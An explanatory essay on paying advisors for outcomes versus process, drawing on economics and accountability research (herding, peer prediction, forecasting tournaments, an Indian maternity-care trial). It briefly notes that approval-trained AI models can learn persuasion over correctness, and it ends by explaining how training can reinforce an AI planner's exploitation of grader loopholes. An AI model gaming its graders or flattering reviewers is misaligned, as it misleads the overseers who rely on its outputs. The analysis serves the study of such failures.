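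Supervisors' ratings are also often too lenient and too close together, as Kusterer and Sliwka note. In 1980 James Medoff and Katharine Abraham reported that 95 per cent of some 7,000 performance ratings were either "good" or "outstanding". If nearly everyone gets one of two grades, a careful advisor earns little more than a careless one.

A supervisor may also have favourites. Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations* argues that firms respond by making pay less sensitive to performance and by handing out rewards through bureaucratic procedures. Firms could check each supervisor's ratings directly, but one problem is that this can create yes-men.

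A checklist leaves less room for the reviewer's opinions and favouritism, but advisors can learn to satisfy it without improving the advice. If the engineer pays €2,500 for each of eight standards met, a consultant can collect the payment for considering alternatives by adding a paragraph on an option he never took seriously. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that colleagues approve one another's work as a mutual favour, and that analysts put effort into looking rigorous when they should be studying the outside world. Colleagues may also miss errors because they think alike or because somebody senior has intimidated them. Patil and colleagues add that people in an organisation with well-known standards for good work may follow an inadequate practice because everyone accepts it.

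### Recommending what a skilled advisor would probably say

Even a reviewer with no favourites and no opinion of the report can push advisors towards the conventional answer. Suppose exactly one of two options, A and B, is right, and everyone knows beforehand that there is a 60 per cent chance it is A. Half of all advisors are skilled, and their research points to the right option 90 per cent of the time. The other half's research does so only 50 per cent of the time. Advisors don't know which group they are in.

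When an advisor's research points to B, B has a 61 per cent chance of being right, so the advisor should recommend it. But suppose a reviewer sees only the recommendation and pays according to how likely the advisor is to be skilled. A is usually right, so if everyone reports honestly, skilled advisors recommend it 58 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 50 per cent. Recommending A therefore makes an advisor look more skilled.

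| What the reviewer sees | Estimated chance of skill if he says B | Estimated chance of skill if he says A |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recommendation | 46% | 54% |
| The recommendation and whether it was right | 46% on average | 35% on average |

The figures are for an advisor whose research points to B. If the reviewer never learns which option was right, the advisor gains by saying A. Every advisor in his position has the same incentive, and once they all say A, the reviewer learns nothing about their skill. The client also gets the right option only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if the advice were honest.

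Once the reviewer sees the outcome, an advisor who was right has a 64 per cent chance of being skilled, and one who was wrong has a 17 per cent chance. Saying A when he thinks B is more likely would therefore lower the advisor's expected rating. In this example, honesty still gives him the higher expected rating if there is at least a 44 per cent chance that the outcome arrives in time to affect it.

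The example follows the model in Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), which separates seeing an expert's action from seeing its consequences. Prat shows that the more likely a client is to see the consequences, the more she can see of the action without causing the expert to conform.

But letting the client see the recommendation can do harm even when the client always sees the result. In an example from Prat's paper, half of the experts are good, and there are two equally likely states, which we can call a steel shortage and no shortage. A good expert always recognises a coming shortage, but if none is coming, his signal is a coin toss. A bad expert's signal is a coin toss in both states.

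If experts reported their signals honestly, one who missed a shortage would reveal himself as bad, but one who predicted a shortage that never came would look no worse than before, because good and bad experts guess alike when there is no shortage. Predicting a shortage therefore never makes an expert look worse than predicting none, so an expert whose signal indicates no shortage will not report it. The forecasts become useless and are right only half the time.

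Now suppose the person judging the expert learns only whether the expert was right. A success raises the chance that he is good from 50 to 60 per cent, and a failure lowers it to a third. The expert wants to be right, so he follows his signal and succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time. (Prat's draft of March 2005 gives two fifths for a failure, which seems to be a slip, since the two estimates would then not average 50 per cent when weighted by how often each occurs.)

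This remedy suits experts who act for the client, because a client who has to choose between A and B herself can't avoid hearing the recommendation. An investor, for example, can look at a fund's returns without looking at what it owns. Prat connects this with a 1992 finding by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny that the shares held by American pension funds did worse than those held by mutual funds, even though professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. Pension fund managers had to explain their strategies to clients, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. The comparison fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

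Governments that publish their internal advice often delay publication. According to Prat, more than 30 countries had open-government codes, and all the codes allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden released working papers and internal recommendations only after the government had carried out the decision, when voters could begin to judge the results.

This advice conflicts with that of Foster and Young, who wanted fund managers to reveal their positions so that investors could catch someone like Oz. But disclosure would also give an honest manager a reason to hold what investors expect a good manager to hold. Another drawback of frequent disclosure, described in *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), is that managers with poor reputations can copy other managers' portfolios more easily.

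### Copying the previous advisor

Suppose the owner asks two advisors in turn whether option A or option B is better, and the second knows that the first honestly recommended A. That recommendation raised the probability that A is better from 60 to 78 per cent. The second advisor's research points to B, which brings the probability back down to 60. If he wants to be right, he will recommend A. He would also have recommended A if his research had pointed to A, so the owner learns nothing from his recommendation.

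The owner may not mind the copying if the two options are worth the same to her. But suppose the right choice would earn her €1 million if it is A and €2 million if it is B. If she knew both advisors' findings, she would choose B and expect €800,000. The advisor's copied recommendation leads her to choose A instead, for an expected €600,000, and she has paid for a second opinion that she didn't get.

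The economics literature on this problem starts with *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which showed that managers may imitate one another's investments and ignore their own information because they care about their reputations. In the model, skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes because, as *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) puts it, they "observe a piece of the same truth". A manager whose investment fails along with others' can therefore share the blame.

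Suppose A and B are equally likely beforehand, and skilled advisors always reach the same conclusion, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Unskilled advisors each guess at random. If the second advisor disagrees with the first and turns out to be wrong, the chance that he is skilled falls from 50 to 7 per cent. If he agrees and both are wrong, it falls only to 33 per cent, because two skilled advisors could have made the same mistake. When his research contradicts the first advisor's advice, he can expect a rating of about 50 per cent if he copies that advice and 33 per cent if he reports his own finding.

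Herding doesn't require this kind of shared error, except in a special case where both states of the world start out equally likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed this in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, correcting Scharfstein and Stein, who had thought shared error was necessary. The second advisor who says A at 60 per cent, for example, herds without any shared error. In a long enough sequence of such advisors, herding is certain to begin, whatever people believed at the start.

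Established advisors may be less likely to herd. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which studies stock analysts, argues that a high reputation makes analysts more confident in their own information and protects them if they are wrong. The 2009 paper on delegated portfolios similarly finds conditions under which managers with good reputations do their own research and those with poor reputations herd.

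The owner can prevent copying by asking both advisors before either has heard the other. She then gets two independent findings, but she still has to pay in a way that makes each advisor report his own.

### Paying when the client accepts

Many advisors get paid only if the client buys what they recommend. An advisor's expected pay for a recommendation is then the fee multiplied by the chance that the client accepts it. Whether the recommendation is good for the client affects the advisor's expected pay only if it changes the fee or the chance of acceptance.

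Suppose the owner thinks she needs a second press, while the consultant knows that rearranging the shifts would raise output just as much. He sees an 80 per cent chance that she would accept the press and a 40 per cent chance that she would accept the new shifts. If either recommendation earns him €3,000 when she accepts it, he expects €2,400 from the press and €1,200 from the shifts, so he recommends the press and confirms her mistake. If the manufacturer pays him €10,000 for selling the press, he expects €8,000 from it. He would then recommend it even if she had never wanted one and was only 15 per cent likely to agree, because he would still expect €1,500.

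Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, looked for both effects by having trained people visit financial advisers and pose as clients with different investment portfolios. Some chased returns, buying whatever had recently gone up. The advisers encouraged this mistake, which suited their own financial interests. Others held well-diversified, low-fee portfolios, which did not suit those interests. The advisers contradicted these clients, though apparently not for the clients' benefit, and pushed them towards actively managed funds with higher fees.

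The advice was no better in India, where Anagol, Cole and Sarkar ran field experiments with life insurance agents (*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, 2017). The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid high commissions and were worse than available alternatives. They went along with uninformed customers' beliefs, even wrong ones. They also seemed to focus more on maximising premiums than on how much cover customers needed.

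In a 2013 version of the Indian study, Anagol and colleagues found that when a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one product, agents switched to other products with high commissions that the rule did not cover. An agent who recommends a bad product may sincerely think it is good, but ignorance alone would not explain this switch.

Competition among advisors might not improve their advice. In a statement to Congress, Schoar pointed out that less scrupulous advisors can lure poorly informed customers with exaggerated claims, making it hard for honest advisors to compete. A client who could see through such claims would have less need of an advisor. AI models trained on people's approval are also judged by people who may not see through exaggerated claims, so the models can learn to be persuasive instead of correct.

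### Reviewers who know how it turned out

A review protects an advisor from bad luck only if the reviewer ignores the outcome. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested whether people can do this. They described decisions other people had made under uncertainty, including medical ones such as whether to operate, and asked participants to rate the quality of the thinking. Participants saw versions of the same case with good and bad outcomes.

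Participants rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though the decision maker had the same information in both versions. They also considered the decision maker more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. When the decisions were gambles for money, participants rated the choice more highly if the rejected option would have done badly. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected the ratings anyway.

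An owner who can't see everything her advisor knew has a good reason to look at outcomes, since a failed project is some evidence against him. Baron and Hershey's participants did not have this excuse, because they were told what the decision maker knew. The researchers suggested that knowing the outcome affects judgments partly by making the arguments on one side come to mind more easily. After a failed operation, for example, the risks seem more important.

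Suppose the engineer reviews the report on project A only after the product has launched. He thinks the report deserves €15,000, but he unintentionally awards €17,000 if A has succeeded and €12,000 if it has failed. The consultant is now on result pay with €5,000 at stake, although nobody agreed to that. Because more of his pay depends on luck, he may also start to prefer advice that is easy to defend after a failure.

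The owner can avoid the problem by having the engineer finish his review before she builds anything. Employers find this harder because annual appraisals and promotions come after many of the events that employees advised on. An intelligence analyst may meet every standard on the checklist and still get a poor appraisal or miss a promotion if an attack he thought unlikely happens. Hiding the outcome from the reviewer also works, unless the outcome has been in the news.

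### Bonuses that depend on trust

The client may also lie about her judgment. Suppose the owner promises her consultant a €15,000 bonus for each year in which she is satisfied with his advice. Once she has the advice, she can avoid paying by claiming that it disappointed her, and no court can tell whether she is lying.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy analysed such promises in 1994. They assumed that an employer who breaks her word loses the worker's trust for good and has to fall back on a written contract based on whatever she can measure objectively. She keeps her promise to pay a bonus b if

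$$b \le \frac{V - V_0}{r}$$

where V is what the arrangement with the bonus earns her each year, V₀ is what the best written contract alone would earn her, and r is the interest rate. If trust is worth €4,000 a year to the owner and the interest rate is 10 per cent, her consultant can rely on any bonus up to €40,000.

Better accounting could end this arrangement. Suppose a new system measures savings so well that trust is worth only €1,000 a year to her. She can now credibly promise at most €10,000. The consultant no longer believes she will pay a €15,000 bonus, so he stops doing the work she could reward only by judging it herself. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that a good enough written contract can make every such promise impossible to believe, including promises that would otherwise have led to the best possible result. They also found cases where combining a written contract with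 a promise is profitable although neither would be on its own.

A consultant hired for a single project has no prospect of future business to protect him from an unfair verdict. He and the owner may also honestly disagree about how well he did. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) models a firm and a worker who each form a private opinion of how a project went. If the worker thinks too highly of his own performance, he could mistake a fair verdict for cheating.

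An outside reviewer like the engineer doesn't keep the money he withholds, but he needs a reason to read the report properly. In *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations*, Castro-Pires (2023) studies a manager who has to work herself and who privately sees a signal of her subordinate's effort. The firm pays them both based on the team's output and the rating she gives. In this model, a two-grade scale works as well as any finer one.

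Castro-Pires also finds conditions under which a forced ranking does better than individual ratings. Rankings have a further advantage if the client is the one tempted to cheat. If the owner commits €30,000 to three consultants and divides it according to their rank, she can't save money by undervaluing any of them. But each consultant then gains if the other two do badly.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

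A client who can't wait for outcomes and doesn't trust a single reviewer can compare several advisors' reports. Paying the advisors simply for agreeing, however, would give one with an unusual finding a reason to suppress it.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a more careful comparison, called peer prediction, in 2005. In the earlier example with options A and B, A is right with a probability of 60 per cent and an advisor of unknown skill is right 70 per cent of the time. Two advisors report separately. The owner calculates a 61 per cent chance that the second will say A if the first says A, and a 46 per cent chance if the first says B. She treats that probability as the first advisor's forecast of the second's report and gives it a Brier score.

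An advisor whose research points to B believes there is a 46 per cent chance that the other advisor will say A, provided the other is honest. If he says B, he is scored on that forecast, and his expected loss is 0.248. If he says A, his expected loss is 0.272. At €20,000 per unit of loss, lying costs him about €480 on average. The owner can work out the payment without knowing which option was right.

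But advisors can earn even more by lying together. If both always say A, each gets a forecast of 61 per cent for something that is certain to happen, and his loss is only 0.15. Each then earns about €1,800 more than if both were honest, and neither has to do any research.

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to remove the reward for always giving the same answer. The client asks several questions, pays two advisors when their answers to the same question match, and deducts the same amount when one advisor's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. If both always say A, they match in both comparisons and earn nothing. On questions like the one about A and B, two honest advisors match 58 per cent of the time on the same question and about 50 per cent of the time on different ones, so they earn a little on average.

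Advisors can still agree on something easier to see than the truth. Suppose the cheaper option is A in half of the questions, and both advisors always recommend the cheaper one. They match every time on the same question and half the time on different ones, and earn about six times as much as honest advisors. In 2016 Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed that this problem is unavoidable whenever people can coordinate on cues that take little effort to observe. They recommended having a trusted evaluator check some of the answers. A client with such an evaluator can pay advisors for agreeing with the evaluator on the checked answers, which requires fewer checks than many peer-prediction schemes do.

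In 2017, Jens Witkowski, Pavel Atanasov, Lyle Ungar and Andreas Krause introduced proxy scoring, which replaces the outcome with an estimate of its probability, such as the average of other people's forecasts. If the forecaster reports p and the estimate is y, his loss is (p − y)², which the client can calculate the same day. He does best by reporting the value he expects y to have on average, so proxy scoring rewards honesty if that value equals his own belief.

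A good proxy also takes luck out of the score. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 per cent while another says 50. Under the ordinary Brier score, the better forecaster leads by 0.16 if the event happens and trails by 0.24 if it doesn't. His average lead is 0.04, and he would need more than 80 similar questions before that lead was twice its standard error. With a proxy of exactly 70 per cent, he leads by 0.04 every time. Using data from a large forecasting tournament on world politics, Witkowski and his co-authors found that proxy scores could compete with ordinary scores when there were few questions.

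The method gives the wrong reward to a forecaster who knows something the others have missed. If he thinks a tariff is 90 per cent likely but knows that the others' average forecast is 50 per cent, he does best by reporting 50. Hiding the average from him helps only if he can't guess it.

In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and keeps them apart. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and scores worse the further the prediction is from it. If the two groups cannot coordinate on an answer in advance, the truth may be their easiest target.

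Whether a forecaster does best by giving his honest forecast depends on how he expects the other group to work. Suppose a well-known government estimate puts a risk at 20 per cent, his own research suggests 40, and he considers the two equally reliable. His honest forecast is 30 per cent. If the other group pools its members' research well enough for its median to be close to the truth, 30 is also his best prediction of that median. But if each member works alone and averages the government's figure with a private finding, their median will probably be about 25. If he expects them to make the same adjustment, his best prediction is 22.5. Each further step of this reasoning moves his answer closer to 20, until his own research no longer affects it.

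Letting each group discuss its evidence therefore improves the forecasts and also gives members of the other group a reason to be honest. Karger and his co-authors tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did have answers, and reported that forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as forecasters scored on what happened. Forecasters may not take the strategic reasoning very far in practice, or they may trust the other group to find the truth. The result is harder to extend to questions without answers, where both groups may have learned from the same experts and the same mistaken studies. Each group would then correctly predict the other's error and earn an excellent score.

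## Experiments that compare outcome and process incentives

Psychologists have run many experiments on outcome and process incentives, usually without changing anyone's pay. Instead, they vary what they call accountability, telling some participants that they will have to answer for their results and others that they will have to explain how they reached their decisions.

*Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* (Markman and Tetlock, 2000) reports an experiment with typical instructions, in which 51 psychology students chose between shares in two companies four times. Students accountable for outcomes expected a short interview about their performance and a comparison with other students' results. Students accountable for process expected an equally short interview in which they would have to justify their choices, after which the experimenter would score the quality of their reasoning.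 The process students took more notice of close calls, putting more money into shares that had nearly won and less into shares that had nearly lost. This may be a sensible way to learn, because an investment that only just succeeded was probably riskier than one that succeeded easily.

### Early laboratory results

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw studied people who had already invested in a failing course of action. According to Markman and Tetlock's summary, people held accountable for their process became less committed to the losing course, while those held accountable for outcomes became more committed. People judged on results may feel they have to defend their earlier investment, whereas people judged on their reasoning expect a good evaluation if they reason well, even if the investment fails.

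Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published two often-cited experiments in 1996. Participants estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. Those accountable for process expected an interview about how they had made their judgments. Those accountable for outcomes expected no interview. Instead, the experimenters would compare their answers with a statistical model's predictions, and good answers could earn a bonus. A control group was not accountable for anything.

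*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that process accountability improved calibration in one of these experiments and discrimination in the other, but did not affect overall accuracy. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often events happen, and discrimination is how well someone tells likely cases from unlikely ones.

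A forecaster can be good at telling cases apart and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a town is made up of two equally large groups, and 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second support a new road. One judge puts the chance that a person is a supporter at 90 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second. He can tell the groups apart but is overconfident, and his average Brier loss is 0.25. Another judge says 50 per cent for everybody. She is perfectly calibrated, because half the town supports the road, but she cannot tell anyone apart, and her loss is also 0.25. If the overconfident judge had said 70 and 30 per cent, his loss would have been 0.21. Process accountability seems to have improved calibration somewhat in this way, but not enough to show in the overall score. It also made participants more likely to use irrelevant information.

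Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance. But Patil and colleagues argue that most laboratory experiments gave process accountability an unfair advantage. Unlike many employees, participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluator favoured, so they had to reason in a way anyone would find defensible, which tends to make people weigh evidence more evenly. The promise of an interview may also have made the process groups feel that the researchers valued their views, while some of the outcome groups were offered only a bonus.

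### Tasks where careful analysis works

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, found that people accountable for process did better than people accountable for outcomes in simple tasks but not in complex ones. In three studies, participants learned to estimate a number from several clues. In the simple tasks, each clue added its own amount to the answer. In the complex tasks, the effect of one clue depended on the others.

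De Langhe and his co-authors explain that process accountability makes people better at working out how much each clue counts, and this method fails when the clues interact. They also found that the effects varied with analytical intelligence and thinking style. Hoffmann and colleagues add that participants who scored low on a scale of rational thinking applied the analytical method more consistently when they had to answer for their process. (Patil and colleagues' review goes further and describes outcome accountability as better for complex tasks, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that the two groups were equally accurate.)

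Hoffmann and colleagues then tested whether having to explain one's judgments helps at all. Their participants learned to estimate how toxic imaginary bugs were from four visible features, such as the length of the wings. In the simple version, the toxicity was

$$y = 4x_1+3x_2+2x_3+x_4$$

with each feature scored from 0 to 5. In the complex version, the formula also multiplied some features together. Everyone learned the right answer after each of 250 practice bugs. After 20 of them, one group also had to explain its estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

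The explanations didn't make participants more accurate. When participants judged new bugs on the scale from 0 to 50, the explainers' typical error was 6.2 in both versions, compared with 5.5 in the complex version and 5.8 in the simple one for participants who had only practised. The amount of information in a person's explanations had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03 and 0.16), so a reviewer who paid for informative explanations would not have been rewarding good estimates.

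Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked beneficial in earlier studies because outcome accountability made the comparison group perform worse. Their own experiments can't confirm this because all participants earned money for accuracy. The experiments tested what happens when a client who already pays for accuracy also demands explanations.

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that when a rule works only some of the time, people accountable for process tend to follow it too closely, while people accountable for outcomes tend to stray too far from it.

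How much each mistake reduces accuracy depends on the rule. Suppose a rule picks the better of two suppliers 70 per cent of the time. A buyer who always follows it is right just as often, but one who overrides it at random a quarter of the time is right only 60 per cent of the time. If the market changes and the rule's accuracy falls to 40 per cent, the second buyer does better, at 45 per cent. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers likewise conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on how good the prescribed rules are and how much of the uncertainty can't be removed. The benefits also depend on group norms. Norms that focus people on themselves reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and norms that focus them on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability.

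Careful analysis may help when choosing investments within a firm. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, describes an eye-tracking study in which people who focused on process made better decisions and got the best results more often than people who focused on outcomes. He also warns that process accountability can overload managers with information, so that they concentrate on unimportant details.

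### Ten months of forecasting

Most laboratory experiments last a single session, which gives people little chance to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment, which was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory or whether Ebola would reach the European Union. They could update each forecast until the question closed.

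Everyone took the same 90-minute training, which covered skills such as looking up how often similar events had happened and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be accountable for outcomes, for process, or for an equal mix of the two. About two-thirds worked in teams, but teamwork made little difference to the effects of accountability.

The outcome group received Brier scores, while the process group received a score out of 100, half of it based on behaviour. To choose which behaviours to reward, Chang and colleagues looked for habits that correlated with accuracy in the first three years of the tournament. They gave points for the number of forecasts made per question, links included in written explanations, news stories opened on the site, and explanations submitted for rating. These points ranged from 0 for the worst forecaster to 50 for the best. Forecasters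 knew roughly how the score worked but not which habits counted, so it was hard to inflate.

The other half came from other forecasters. About 11 of them rated each explanation from one to five for how useful it was and how well it applied the training. They were not competing with the explanation's author and could not see his name or probability, so he had no obvious way to flatter them or trade favours. The researchers also corrected for unusually harsh or lenient raters.

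| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Outcomes and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who puts about 63 per cent on the right answer scores 0.28, and one who puts 59 per cent on it scores 0.33. The outcome group's advantage is therefore real but modest.

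Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, because the guidelines would protect beginners from common errors, and to hold people back later. Only the later disadvantage appeared. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew as each question approached its closing date. It was also larger for questions later in the season, although this second pattern was weaker when the researchers measured accuracy by Brier score rather than by the plain distance between forecast and outcome.

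The differences between individuals were smaller. The typical process forecaster scored 0.018 worse than the typical outcome forecaster, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as outcome forecasters. On early questions, individuals in the process and outcome groups did equally well.

The gap between the groups' average forecasts was about 0.053, roughly three times the gap between individuals. For forecasts pᵢ with average p̄, and an outcome x of 1 or 0,

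$$\text{average of }(p_i-x)^2 = (\bar p-x)^2 + \text{average of }(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The last term is the spread of the forecasts, and a larger spread means more individual errors cancel out in the average. If the two gaps are comparable, the spread must have been about 0.035 smaller in the process group. This estimate is rough because Chang and colleagues' two analyses weight days and questions differently. But it suggests that process accountability made people's forecasts more alike, as models of conformity would predict, and that this reduced the accuracy of the group's average more than the accuracy of individual forecasters.

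The process score's failure to improve accuracy is surprising, because the habits it rewarded had been associated with accuracy for three years. Forecasters in the experiment who reported using more of the methods from the training were also more accurate, and *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, the paper's appendix, shows that this was equally true in all three groups. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use the methods was the least accurate. One explanation is that well-informed forecasters tend to update often and cite many sources, but updating more often to earn points doesn't make someone well informed. The habits predicted accuracy until the researchers rewarded them, much as the factory's savings figure is more reliable when nobody's pay depends on it.

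### More persuasive explanations

Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the explanations they saw from forecasters in the process group, compared with 8.2 per cent from the outcome group. Their forecasts became more accurate in 85 per cent of these cases, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. A thousand readings would therefore produce about 90 improved forecasts if the process group had written the explanations and about 70 if the outcome group had.

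This benefits a client who makes the decision herself, because good advice helps her only if she follows it. But the process group's explanations seem to have been more persuasive without being more informative. Readers also rated them as more useful, but in the appendix's analysis, the group made little difference once the researchers accounted for the length of the explanations and the number of methods the forecasters reported using. More accurate forecasters tended to write more useful explanations, so readers were not simply rewarding length. Nobody in the tournament gained by misleading a reader, though, whereas an advisor with a press to sell could use the same skill to talk a client into buying it.

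### Weaknesses of the tournament evidence

Forecasters who were not accountable for anything scored 0.41, worse than those under any kind of accountability, but Chang and colleagues caution that they did not assign people to this group at random. These forecasters joined after reading about the tournament in the media, faced fewer entry requirements, and received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably explains little of the gap, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27. Differences in who was recruited and the lack of feedback could explain much more.

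Random assignment makes the comparison between the outcome, hybrid and process groups stronger, but the groups differed in more than what they were held accountable for. The outcome group received a new accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group received a score once a month, and for the first three months it got examples of good explanations instead of peer ratings. It could see how events turned out, but it didn't receive a full breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended. The outcome group may have learned faster partly because its feedback was quicker and easier to understand.

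The sample feedback letter in the appendix is addressed to the process group, but it opens by telling forecasters that they will be judged on accuracy, before describing the process score. This is probably a slip. If forecasters received the letter in that form, some may have thought that both accuracy and process counted, which would have made the two groups more alike. More people also dropped out of the process group. Among those working alone, 78 per cent stayed to the end, compared with 86 per cent in the outcome group.

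Chang and colleagues tried only one version of each scheme and acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a different process score. The experiment also varied how forecasters were evaluated but not how they were paid, so the results don't show what forecasters would do for a large fee. Forecasters could not affect whether Russia annexed territory, so they had no temptation to tamper with the result or steer somebody's decision.

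### Paying for care or for healthy mothers in India

*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with maternity care providers in rural Karnataka, in southern India. It compared payments for inputs, meaning the care that providers gave, with payments for outputs, meaning their patients' health. Because these providers treat patients themselves, the trial is evidence about incentives in general more than about advice.

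According to *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the researchers offered input contracts to 38 private providers, output contracts to 53, and no incentive to 44. Input contracts paid for good practice in pregnancy, childbirth and newborn care above a set baseline. Output contracts paid for reducing heavy bleeding after birth, pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure) and sepsis below a baseline, with a bonus if no newborn died. Either contract could pay up to about $2,700, slightly more than 15 per cent of a specialist's salary. All three groups received official guidelines on maternity care.

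About a year later, the researchers surveyed 2,895 mothers. Input contracts had reduced the chance of heavy bleeding by 8.4 percentage points and output contracts by 7.4, or roughly a fifth in each case. Providers under both contracts used similar methods, such as giving more medicine to reduce bleeding. Neither contract reduced sepsis, pre-eclampsia or newborn deaths. Providers thought deaths after birth depended mostly on care at home, and those on output contracts may have concentrated on bleeding because they could do more about it.

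The output contracts paid an average of $1,033 per provider, compared with $252 for the input contracts. J-PAL concludes that paying for inputs was more cost-effective, but this depends partly on the rates the researchers chose. A less generous output contract might have worked just as well.

Luck may also have raised the cost of the output contracts. The survey covered about 21 mothers per provider, and without the contracts more than a third of mothers had heavy bleeding. Chance alone would therefore typically move a provider's measured rate by about 10 percentage points, which is more than either contract's effect. If payments depended on samples like these, and providers owed nothing when their rate rose above the baseline, some would have been paid for a lucky year, as hedge fund managers are.

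Skill seems to have mattered only under the output contracts. Under those contracts, bleeding fell by 11 percentage points more among patients of providers with advanced obstetric training than among patients of less qualified providers. The better-trained providers also seemed more willing to try new ways of delivering care. Under input contracts, providers did equally well whatever their training. This fits the argument that paying for results lets experts use what they know. But the result comes from splitting a group of 53 providers, and Mohanan and colleagues say only that those with advanced qualifications "may have performed better". The same caution applies to J-PAL's report that output contracts worked for less conscientious providers and for emotionally stable ones but not for the rest.

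The main result also changed between versions of the study. An earlier conference abstract, *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care*, reported that input contracts reduced heavy bleeding by 28 per cent and that output contracts brought no improvement. *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, a summary from 3ie, which funds such evaluations, gives the same result. The abstract explained the difference partly by risk, since providers may do less when their effort could go unrewarded. In the published version, output contracts worked about as well as input contracts, so there was no difference to explain. The evidence that input contracts helped is therefore more consistent than the evidence on output contracts.

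### Feedback, noise, known methods and skill

Forecasters accountable for outcomes did best, probably because they had so many results to learn from. They did so even though world politics is full of luck, which in the standard formula for a share of the result is a reason to rely less on outcomes. The gap between the outcome and process groups was 3.6 times its standard error over 135 questions. Over ten questions, it would have been about equal to its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. A client therefore has to consider how many results she will see as well as how noisy each one is. The factory owner, who launches one product every few years, can't rely on accuracy scores the way a bank that buys hundreds of forecasts a year can.

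Process incentives work best when a known method produces most of the result. Medicines that reduce bleeding are one such method, and in Karnataka paying for better care achieved as much as paying for healthier mothers, at a quarter of the cost. The tournament's guidelines were also useful, but they left out much of what makes a forecast accurate, such as knowing which piece of news matters. Chang and colleagues add that the more precisely an employer can specify a good process, the easier it is to give the job to an algorithm.

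Skilled people may gain more from outcome incentives, and less skilled or less analytical people from process incentives. The trial in India and the simple estimation tasks both suggest this, but only through comparisons within small groups.

Clients can reward both outcomes and process. In the tournament, the hybrid forecasters were individually about as accurate as those accountable for outcomes and almost as persuasive as those accountable for process, although the average of their forecasts was slightly less accurate than the outcome group's. This supports Raith's argument for using both kinds of measure, but Chang and colleagues tested only an equal split. A client with many results to judge by could probably put more weight on accuracy and use the review mainly to get clear explanations. The factory owner would have to put more weight on the engineer's review and would want an engineer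 who knows which methods work.

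## What changes when the advisor is an AI planner in training

A developer can train an AI planner by grading its plans on their results (outcome grading) or on a judge's opinion of them before they are carried out (process grading). A grade resembles pay, but it affects the advisor differently.

The consultant comes to the factory with his own aims, such as money and free time. The owner's offer changes what he has to do to satisfy those aims, but not the aims themselves. A training signal changes the advisor itself, whether or not it has any aims. The AI system writes several plans, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make plans like the high-scoring ones more likely.

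Suppose the system writes a bold plan with probability π and a cautious one otherwise, and the two kinds earn average grades of R₁ and R₂. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push towards the bold plan is proportional to

$$\pi(1-\pi)(R_1-R_2)$$

The last bracket is the incentive an economist would calculate. The rest depends on how often the system already writes each kind of plan. If it writes bold plans 1 per cent of the time, the push is about 25 times weaker than if it writes them half the time. A consultant can find a loophole by reading his contract, but training can't reinforce a loophole until the system has tried it. (A system that can reason about how graders work may try it early.)

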